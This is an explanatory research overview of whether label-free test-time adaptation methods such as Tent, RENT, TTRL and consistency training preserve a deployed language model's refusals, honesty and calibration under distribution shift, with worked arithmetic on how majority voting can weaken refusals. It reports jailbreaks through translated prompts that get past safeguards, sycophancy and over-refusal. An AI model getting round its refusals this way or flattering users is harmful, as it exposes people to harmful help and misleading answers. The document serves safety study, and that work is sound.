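# Whether unsupervised adaptation of deployed models preserves safety behaviour under distribution shift

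## What does it mean to adapt a deployed model without labels?

Unsupervised adaptation means updating the weights of a machine-learning model (the numbers that determine its outputs) after deployment, using new inputs without human labels or verified answers. Engineers do this to keep the model useful when its inputs change. The safety question is whether the adapted model still refuses what it should refuse and is as honest as it was before.

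Suppose a company runs a support assistant built on a large language model. The developer trained the model mostly on English messages from ordinary customers, and trained it to refuse certain requests, such as how to get into someone else's account. Then the company opens in Kenya and half the messages come in Swahili, or it signs a hospital chain whose staff write in abbreviations. The assistant's answers get worse. The company receives thousands of these new messages, but nobody has written correct replies to them, and hiring people to do so would take months.

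The old messages come from what researchers call the source distribution, and the new ones come from the target distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, describe two common shifts for language models, both of which the support assistant has encountered: specialist terms from fields such as medicine or agriculture, and variation in how people write, including dialect and slang.

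One way to adapt a model without labels is to train it on its own answers. Suppose the assistant drafts eight replies to the same Swahili billing question, and six of them name the same fee. The system then trains the model towards that fee. The fee is a pseudo-label, an answer from the model that stands in for a human label, and generating pseudo-labels and training on them is called self-training. Nothing in this process checks the fee, so if the six drafts share a mistake, training makes the mistake more frequent. Some methods don't use pseudo-labels. Hu and colleagues train on the text of the incoming question, expecting that a model that predicts the questions better will also answer them better.

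Either way, the company hopes the resulting assistant handles Swahili. It also wants the assistant to keep refusing to help with account theft in both languages, but the training signal contains nothing about refusing such requests.

### Which updates count

An update can last for one reply or permanently. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these episodic and continual persistence. In the episodic case, the system adjusts the weights to the incoming request, answers, and restores the old weights, whereas in the continual case it keeps the change for everyone who writes afterwards. A temporary update that weakens refusals therefore affects one conversation, while a lasting one affects all users, and later updates build on the error, sometimes until the model collapses. The survey also notes that an update's lifetime is separate from the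 amount of evidence behind it, so a system can learn from a single message and keep the result indefinitely.

Test-time training (TTT) is the usual name for updating a model's weights on the same inputs it has to handle, whether or not the update lasts.

Here, adaptation means changing a deployed model's weights. Many techniques improve a model's answers without doing this. Retrieval puts relevant documents into the prompt, and self-consistency samples many answers and returns the most common one. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is easy to confuse with self-consistency because it also samples many answers and finds the most common one. But TTRL then rewards the samples that match that answer and updates the weights, so the model is no longer the one the developer tested. Niu and colleagues use a wider category, "test-time learning", which also includes rewritten prompts and external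 memory. These can change an assistant's behaviour too, but an operator can delete a prompt to undo its effect.

### Origins in image classification

The idea comes from computer vision. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to make image classifiers cope with blur, snow and sensor noise that were absent from their training images. They also trained the network to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no labels. The two tasks shared the network's lower layers. Before classifying each test image, they updated the shared layers with ten training steps on the rotation task, using that image alone. The standard version discarded the updates after each image, while an online version took one step per image and kept them.

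Both versions beat a fixed network on all fifteen types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged small photographs. Sun and colleagues also tested the undamaged originals, so the evaluation covered both source and target from the beginning, at least for accuracy. A plain network got 8.9% of the originals wrong, a network with the rotation task added in training got 8.1% wrong, and test-time training lowered the error by another 0.2 points.

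The online version of Sun and colleagues' method outperformed a rival that had the whole unlabelled test set in advance. They attributed this to the network's freedom to forget what it had learned about the original images, and wrote that in their setting "forgetting is not harmful and perhaps should even be taken advantage of". That is reasonable for a classifier that will see only noisy photographs from now on, but a support assistant adapted in the same way could forget its refusals.

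*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the second task, so the model no longer needed to be prepared during training. The method adjusts fewer than 1% of the model's parameters to make it more confident in its own predictions on each new batch of images. On ImageNet-C, a larger benchmark of corrupted photographs, it reduced error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler correction. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was adapted to photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The method assumes that confident predictions are usually right, which is a poor assumption for a model that is wrong about 70% of the time.

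Accuracy was all that these experiments put at risk. An image classifier has no refusals to lose.

### The behaviours at stake

For language models, most of the evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Comparing ASRs across papers is risky. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on ASRs that measure different things. Comparing ASRs before and after an update is more reliable when the prompts and scoring stay the same.

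Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process". *OR-Bench* (2024), the largest collection of such prompts, has 80,000 of them. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view when the view is wrong. A tester puts a false opinion into the prompt and counts how often the model agrees. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that multilingual safety benchmarks miss this behaviour because they test only whether a model refuses. Its test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answer options, so clumsy grammar in a language the model handles poorly does not distort the score.

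Honesty also includes calibration and admitting ignorance. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Admitting ignorance means saying "I don't know" when that is true. The natural measure is the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge that it declines to answer, considered alongside the share of questions it could have answered but declined.

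Because labelling thousands of answers by hand is impractical, most studies use a second language model, called a judge, to label each answer as harmful or safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, reports that judges often do little better than chance when the attack, the answering model or the topic differs from the material used to validate them, and that many published attack success rates are too high as a result.

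### Two kinds of shift

Niu and colleagues give the standard definition of covariate shift, in which the inputs change, $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, while the right response to any given input stays the same, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. Applied to safety, this means that the messages change but the rule for which ones to refuse stays the same. There are two cases, depending on which messages change, and they require different experiments.

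In one, only the harmless traffic changes. The hospital staff write in abbreviations, while the account thieves write the same English as before. An experimenter updates the model on the new harmless inputs and then tests it on familiar harmful prompts, so any loss of refusals is a side effect of the update. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They applied TTRL to five small Qwen and Llama models on competition maths problems, then measured ASR on three existing sets of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). On one of these sets, JailbreakV-28k, no model's ASR moved by more than three percentage points. That is somewhat reassuring, though competition maths may not be much of a shift for these models.

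In the other case, the harmful requests themselves take a new form, as when the account thief writes in Swahili. Refusals can then be weaker before anyone updates the model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. When the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. The sample is small (zero in 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 4%), and a small judge model labelled the answers.

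Other measurements show the same effect, but its size varies widely. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe prompts into languages with little training text. The translated prompts got past a widely deployed model's safeguards 79% of the time, against under 1% in English. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices, which gave two open models over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. Human annotators made the final judgement on each answer, and the results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. The new form need not be a whole language, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) also lists prompts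 that mix languages or disguise the script.

All of these tests used frozen models, so they show the gap before an update but not how the update would change it. The gap could narrow or widen. A model with better Swahili might recognise a harmful request that it previously misread, or it might give a competent harmful answer where it used to produce garbled text. Vij and colleagues saw more hallucinated or garbled text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and a garbled answer to a dangerous question is harmless only because the model wasn't able to give a usable one.

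### What "preserved" has to mean

An update preserves safety behaviour if the model refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones, before and after the update, on both source and target inputs. Checking this takes eight measurements. The table gives invented figures for the support assistant and adds a column for one kind of faulty update.

| Test prompts | Measure | Before update | After: behaviour preserved | After: model refuses everything |
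|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English (source) | ASR | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful, Swahili (target) | ASR | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Harmless, English (source) | Share helped | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmless, Swahili (target) | Share helped | 70% | 85% | 0% |

The assistant in the last column is worthless, even though its ASR scores are the best possible in both languages.

Khattar and colleagues saw something close to this in another experiment, when they mixed jailbreak prompts into the maths problems and ran TTRL on the mixture. With one set of jailbreaks, the ASR of Llama-1B on held-out prompts from the same set fell from 18% to 0%. Its maths accuracy fell from 6.2% to 1.2%, whereas TTRL on maths alone had raised it to 10.8%. (Elsewhere the paper gives a starting ASR of 0% for this model on these jailbreaks, so the size of the safety gain is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the drop in maths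 accuracy.) Maths accuracy is only a stand-in for helpfulness, and a wrong answer is different from a refusal, but without the maths scores the result would have looked like a plain success.

Counting refusals is not a reliable substitute for counting harmful answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a test in twelve Indic languages where prompts that demanded a fixed output format increased refusals but did not prevent jailbreaks. It is better to measure safety and over-refusal together. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does this for ordinary safety training with prompts in 44 languages, testing whether the training narrows the gap between languages without increasing over-refusal. It also keeps every variant of a test prompt out of the training data, which matters just as much when a model adapts to a stream of live messages that resemble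 the test prompts.

The honesty behaviours also need to be measured in both directions, because a model that contradicts every user shows no sycophancy, and one that answers "I don't know" to every question never bluffs.

Preserved safety behaviour may still be unacceptable to the company, as when an assistant gives harmful answers to 10% of the Swahili prompts both before and after the update. The before-and-after comparison also depends on the judge's accuracy. An update alters the answering model, which is one of the changes that made judges unreliable in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so some of a measured rise or fall in ASR may come from the judge misreading a new style of answer. Human labels for a sample of answers from before and after the update would reveal such errors.

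## How do the methods learn from unlabelled inputs?

Supervised training moves the model's output towards a known correct answer for each input. Unlabelled inputs lack that answer, so every method needs a substitute. Some use the model's own confidence. Others use the text of the input, the most common of several sampled answers, or the answer the model gives to a plainer version of the same prompt. Whether accuracy rises depends largely on how closely the substitute correlates with correctness on the new inputs.

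### Confidence

Tent, the image method from 2020, works on entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. If a classifier gives class $c$ the probability $p(\hat y_c)$, the entropy is

$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c).$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Tent lowers the average entropy over each batch of test images. Wang and colleagues point out that entropy on a single image can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the most probable class. A batch makes this shortcut harder because all its images share the parameters that change. Those parameters are the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature. Tent also re-estimates each feature's mean and variance from the new images. It leaves the other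 weights alone because they are the model's only remaining record of the source data.

At the harshest setting of CIFAR-10-C, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that gain came from re-estimating the feature statistics, which cut the error to 17.3% without any entropy step. Later methods restricted the entropy step further. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt accuracy and that errors can accumulate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a common remedy, which is to update only on images whose entropy falls below a preset threshold.

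Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, applied the idea to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at step $t$ it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$. Their method, RENT, averages the entropy over the $T$ tokens of an answer and uses the negative as a reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

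Tent minimizes the entropy directly by gradient descent, whereas RENT uses reinforcement learning. Like most of the reinforcement-learning methods here, RENT uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, scores each one, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

For most of their benchmarks, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on the test questions without the answers and then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, went from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024 (30 hard problems from an American school competition) and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 (500 competition problems). Only GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had separate training and test questions. Mistral-7B rose from 38.1% to 49.2% on GSM8K. The other five models gained 1.1 points or less, but they had started between about 75%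 and 96%, so some had little room to improve.

Two controls help to interpret these gains. One rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required format, and the other rewarded it by coin flip. Averaged over five benchmarks, the Qwen model scored 50.2% before this training, 52.8% with either control, and 57.7% with RENT. So about a third of RENT's improvement needed no information about the answers. RENT's lead over majority voting, which scored 55.9%, comes mostly from AIME, where the gap is three questions.

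Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a different measure of confidence in their method, Intuitor. They call it self-certainty:

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big).$$

Here $|o|$ is the length of the answer, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token equal probability, and KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Predictions further from uniform receive a higher reward. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work found it less biased towards long answers than entropy. They also subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the updated and original models to limit how far the model drifts.

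Intuitor was used to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model (one without instruction training), on 7,500 maths problems with the answers removed. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after the same training with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor, but was 8.5% after training with correct maths answers. Moving from maths to code is a real change of inputs, but the model received no updates on programming prompts, so the gain shows that the maths training carried over, not that the model adapted to code.

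### The text of the input

The method of Hu and colleagues, next-token prediction on the incoming messages, needs no sampled answers. For a message of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If a customer writes a billing question in Swahili, the target at each position is the word the customer actually wrote next.

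This target comes from outside the model, so training on it can't reinforce the model's own mistaken answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, therefore class rewards drawn from existing text as external, and rewards based on confidence or voting as intrinsic. The text-based methods they describe include RPT, which rewards correct next-token predictions, and RLP, which has the model write out reasoning before each prediction and rewards it for how much the reasoning improves the prediction. He, Zuo and colleagues expect external rewards to keep working at scales where intrinsic ones fail, but their own experiment on this used an arithmetic puzzle, not text prediction.

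The customer's message contains no reply, though, so any improvement in the answers has to follow indirectly.

### The majority answer

TTRL rewards agreement instead. In Zuo, Zhang and colleagues' *TTRL* (2025), one update has four steps:

1. The model samples $N$ answers to a prompt $x$.
2. A parser extracts the final answer $\hat y_i$ from each sample.
3. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label $y^*$.
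4. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if $\hat y_i = y^*$ and 0 otherwise, and a policy-gradient update makes the rewarded samples more likely.

Training aims to maximise the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(y,y^*)]$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 answers for the vote and train on 32 of them.

A small example shows what the update does. Suppose a customer asks what an invoice comes to after a discount, and the support assistant samples eight replies. Five give 1,200 shillings, two give 1,150 and one gives 900. The majority answer is 1,200, so five samples earn 1, three earn 0, and the mean reward is $\mu = 5/8 = 0.625$. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which states how much better or worse the sample did than its group:

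$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation by dividing by the number of samples, which gives $\sigma = \sqrt{0.625\times 0.375}\approx 0.484$. The advantages are then $0.375/0.484\approx +0.77$ and $-0.625/0.484\approx -1.29$.

| Samples | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Effect if 1,200 is correct | Effect if 1,150 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
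| 5 | 1,200 | 1 | +0.77 | Correct answer becomes more likely | Wrong answer becomes more likely |
| 2 | 1,150 | 0 | −1.29 | Wrong answer becomes less likely | Correct answer becomes less likely |
| 1 | 900 | 0 | −1.29 | Wrong answer becomes less likely | Wrong answer becomes less likely |

Leaving aside GRPO's limits on step size, the update follows the average of $A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ over the samples. The correct total appears nowhere in the calculation. If 1,150 is the right answer, the rewards, the mean and the advantages are exactly the same, and the update pushes the assistant away from the two replies that were right. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes $\sigma$ gets +0.72 and −1.21, again in both cases.)

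The numbers also don't depend on how the minority splits. Three minority answers of 1,150 would each get the same −1.29 as three minority answers that all differed. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for losing this information, and notes that on hard problems the most frequent answer can reflect a systematic error.

When seven of the eight sampled answers agree, each of them gets an advantage of +0.38 and the dissenting answer gets −2.65, so the dissenting answer is pushed down about seven times as strongly as each of the others is pushed up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where the rewards vary little. When all eight answers agree, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

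He and colleagues worked out where repeated updates lead. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. For a fixed reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ on departing from the current model, the best the update can do is raise $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.625$ and $\beta = 1$, one full round raises $p$ to 0.82 and a second raises it to 0.92. Actual training steps raise it by less. But if the majority answer never changes, $p$ still approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. He et al. call this sharpening and show that confidence rewards have a similar effect.

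### How accuracy can rise anyway

Zuo and colleagues found that, after training, the average accuracy of single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems (another school competition) was more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote accuracy. This could not happen if training only sharpened each question's existing majority, because accuracy could then never exceed that of the first vote. The vote itself also became more accurate during training, so the majority must have changed on some questions.

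Training a model on one question evidently affects its answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model, one problem at a time, on six maths problems whose highest-reward answers were mostly wrong. It began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. The model could also correct both when trained on them directly, so they weren't a random choice, but they show that training on wrong answers can help on other problems. Training on a problem rarely corrected the model's answer to it. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems individually with a confidence reward, its top answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

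Zuo and colleagues give another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most samples were wrong in different ways, so they did not match the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0. However, rewards can be mostly correct and still reinforce a wrong answer. If all eight samples are wrong and only two agree, six of the eight rewards (75%) are correct, but the only answer with a positive advantage (+1.73) is wrong.

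*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whether the errors in the majority-vote rewards share a common component across a batch. If they don't, the errors can largely cancel, leaving a signal that resembles the one from true labels. The paper also describes the general question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

Some of the measured improvement is probably not better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. But before training, the smaller 1.5B model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on those of middle difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score on the easiest ones. Its answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. TTRL cut the average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy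 to 71.2%. A good part of that gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the limit.

Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what companies deploy, gained less on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7%, and Qwen3-8B from 82.3% to 89.3%. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. When Zuo and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each benchmark, its accuracy also improved on the others. These tests all measured problem-solving. Khattar and colleagues ran TTRL on mixed traffic and found that it can strengthen or weaken refusals.

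### When the gains stop

He and colleagues tested five intrinsic rewards in longer training runs than most earlier experiments had used. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and compared the results with training on correct answers. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Tuning the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples changed when the decline began, but nearly all settings eventually degraded, and even the most stable one collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

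A reward that multiplies the token probabilities favours short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. A reward that averages entropy over the tokens favours repetition, so the model padded its answers with repeated text. The majority voting and self-certainty rewards also failed, but degraded more slowly.

With training fixed at 600 steps, the model stayed accurate when trained on 32 or 128 different problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When He and colleagues repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 with three random seeds, the model never collapsed at 32 and always did at 512. Training on 32 problems improved results on other benchmarks even when the problems were chosen so that almost every majority answer was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a small set causes local overfitting and leaves the model's general behaviour mostly unchanged.

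This means test-time training appears safe for accuracy on a benchmark of 40 problems, a case He and colleagues also tested directly. A support company with thousands of new messages can't assume the same, though the exact threshold may not apply to its model. In the same paper, a Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps on the full problem set, while a Qwen model previously trained on worked solutions remained stable throughout.

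*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a reason why training on more problems can make things worse. Some parameters move all answers in the same direction, for example towards a format or a favourite number. Such a parameter receives the majority-vote signal from every problem, while a parameter specific to one problem receives only that problem's signal. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The paper also identifies a protective effect when sharpening generalises across problems, so more data isn't always harmful.

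The company would also want to know when to stop training. He et al. propose the "Model Collapse Step", the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, as a measure of how well suited a model is to reinforcement learning. Computing it takes labels, although they say it doesn't, because they define reward accuracy as agreement with the reward that the true answer would give. An operator without labels would have to rely on indirect signs, such as answers becoming shorter or more repetitive.

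Several 2026 successors to TTRL try to make the vote more trustworthy:

- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before its share of the vote grows.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.
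- *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the vote with a different training algorithm, Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It notes that the field had lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

*TTVS* (2026), by contrast, keeps the original vote and 0/1 reward unchanged.

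### Selected answers

A simpler approach is to choose or construct one answer per prompt, called a pseudo-label, and fine-tune the model to reproduce it. The loss is the usual supervised cross-entropy, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$, with the pseudo-label $y$ in place of a human answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) compares five ways of producing the pseudo-label.

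Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. It uses nearly the same signal as RENT, but it trains the model to imitate only that answer, whereas RENT rewards every sample according to the model's confidence in it. Diverse decoding generates candidates by different procedures, such as always taking the likeliest token or searching over several continuations at once, and a separate small model picks the best. Multi-view consistency prompts the model for the answer in three formats (standard, with step-by-step reasoning, and as structured data) and keeps the example only if the standard answer agrees with at least one of the others.

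In self-refinement, the model writes a draft, then revises it when prompted to improve it, and the revision becomes the pseudo-label. In self-rewarding, the model grades its own answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric. Africa and Mani's version uses only one answer per prompt and puts the grade before it in the training text, so poor answers stay in the training data with their low grades.

Africa and Mani measured unwanted behaviour, not accuracy, but the Tent experiments include a useful comparison for accuracy under shift. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on its own predictions above a confidence threshold, and its error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 40.8% to 15.7%, close to Tent's 14.3%. A disadvantage of selecting answers once, before training, is that mistakes in the pseudo-labels remain throughout training, whereas TTRL takes a new vote as the model changes.

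### The answer to a clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain request, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two answer options. The wrapped prompt adds text that should not change the response, such as a remark that the user likes the wrong option. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe both methods and introduce ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

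BCT first lets the current model answer the clean prompt. It then fine-tunes the model for one pass through the data to give the same answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid p_{\text{wrapped}}, y_{<t}), \qquad y\sim p_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(\cdot\mid p_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{init}}$ stands for the weights before training. Irpan and colleagues require fresh answers from the model being trained, because answers from an older, weaker model can reduce the trained model's abilities.

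ACT doesn't use answers at all. It compares the activations, the internal numbers that the network computes as it reads a prompt. Writing $h_{\theta,t,l}$ for the activations at token position $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

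The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means stop-gradient. It treats the clean activations as constants, so that training adjusts only the wrapped activations to match them. Otherwise training could reduce the difference by making the model process the clean prompt as if someone had added the misleading text. The two prompts differ in length, and the loss covers only the run of tokens they share at the end. Computing the loss over all positions made the model's behaviour diverge.

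Irpan and colleagues use both methods mainly to reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks, with some success. The effect on accuracy was small. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, BCT raised the scores of two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models by about two standard errors. The training questions came from other datasets but had a similar format, so this is weak evidence about accuracy under a large shift.

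### A common objective, and what people still supply

Africa and Mani write consistency training as a single objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big].$$

The perturbations $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting the input $x$ or of sampling from the model. The function $f_\theta$ returns the quantity to compare, and $d$ measures the distance between the two results. In TTRL, for instance, the perturbation is random sampling, the compared quantity is the extracted answer, and the distance is 0 if the answer matches the majority and 1 otherwise.

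Entropy minimisation fits the objective less well. Entropy equals $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log p(y)]$, the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself, so the only view serves as its own target. Intuitor and next-token prediction fall outside the objective because they compare the model's predictions with something the model didn't produce.

| Method | Perturbation | Compared quantity | Distance | What people still supply |
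|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | None | Class probabilities | Entropy | A trained classifier, batches of images |
| RENT | None | Token probabilities | Entropy | Chosen questions |
| Intuitor | Outside the objective | Token probabilities and a uniform distribution | KL divergence, maximised | Chosen questions, a clear prompt |
| Next-token prediction | Outside the objective | Predicted tokens and the actual text | Cross-entropy | A choice of texts |
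| TTRL | Random sampling | Extracted final answers | 0 or 1 | Questions with comparable answers, an answer parser |
| Self-confidence | Random sampling | Whole answers | Cross-entropy with the selected answer | A selection rule |
| Diverse decoding | Decoding procedure | Whole answers | Cross-entropy with the selected answer | A separate ranking model |
| Multi-view consistency | Answer format | Meaning of the answers | Keep or discard, then cross-entropy | Formats, a judge prompt |
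| Self-refinement | Draft and revision instruction | Whole answers | Cross-entropy with the revised answer | The revision instruction |
| Self-rewarding | Grading prompt | The answer and its grade | Cross-entropy with the graded answer | A rubric for each task |
| BCT | Added text in the prompt | Answer tokens | Cross-entropy | Clean prompts and wrappers |
| ACT | Added text in the prompt | Activations | Squared distance | Clean prompts and wrappers |

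Learning without labels still depends on human judgement. In the maths experiments, people chose well-posed problems, each with a single short answer. In live traffic, two good replies to a complaint can share hardly any words, and Prabhudesai and colleagues note that majority voting cannot handle long free-form answers. Some variants group answers by meaning before counting them, which depends on a good measure of similarity. The parser also determines what a refusal counts as. In their experiments, Khattar and colleagues used the last token of each reply as its answer, a rule designed for maths.

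BCT and ACT need the most preparation, because someone has to decide which text should not change the model's behaviour. A developer who starts from a clean prompt can write as many wrappers around it as needed. But a deployed model receives messages that are already wrapped, and Irpan and colleagues consider it impractical to recover the clean request from an arbitrary harmful prompt.

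## Why can adaptation change behaviour it was not aimed at?

When the support assistant adapts to Swahili billing questions, its refusals can change even though the training signal contains nothing about them. The update alters weights that the model also uses when it refuses, even if every incoming message is harmless. If some messages are harmful requests, the method also trains on the model's answers to them, just as it trains on answers about invoices.

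### Voting magnifies the commoner response

Suppose an account thief writes in, and the assistant has only two possible responses: a refusal and one particular harmful answer. It refuses with probability $p$, and the system takes five votes. The probability of a refusing majority is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples several responses to a prompt and rewards those that match the majority. If a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time, most of five sampled responses will be refusals 68% of the time. If it refuses 40% of the time, that figure is 32%. On average, TTRL therefore raises a 60% refusal rate and lowers a 40% one. More votes widen the gap, and with the 64 that Zuo and colleagues used, a 60% refusal rate gives a refusing majority about 93% of the time.

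A distribution shift can move the refusal rate for a request across 50%, which changes the behaviour that voting reinforces. If the assistant refuses a request 95% of the time in English but 40% of the time in Swahili, voting on each version tends to strengthen the English refusal and weaken the Swahili one.

The average refusal rate doesn't determine whether refusals rise or fall overall. Suppose the model refuses half of the harmful prompts 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. With five votes, the majority refuses 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, for a slightly lower average of 58%. So a model that usually refuses can still lose refusals overall.

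All of this assumes that harmful answers are similar enough to be counted as the same answer. Two sets of instructions for breaking into an account will seldom be identical, but a parser might well treat every refusal as the same answer. A refusal then needs only two of the five votes to be the most frequent answer. At a refusal rate of 40%, that happens 66% of the time, compared with 32% if it needed three votes, so voting pushes towards refusal even on a request that the model usually answers.

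The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the system compares answers. The two-response arithmetic applies again if a variant that groups answers by meaning, such as the EMPO method that He and colleagues describe, puts all the harmful answers together. The harmful answer can also have the advantage on a multiple-choice question, because it is a single letter, while refusals worded in different ways may split the vote.

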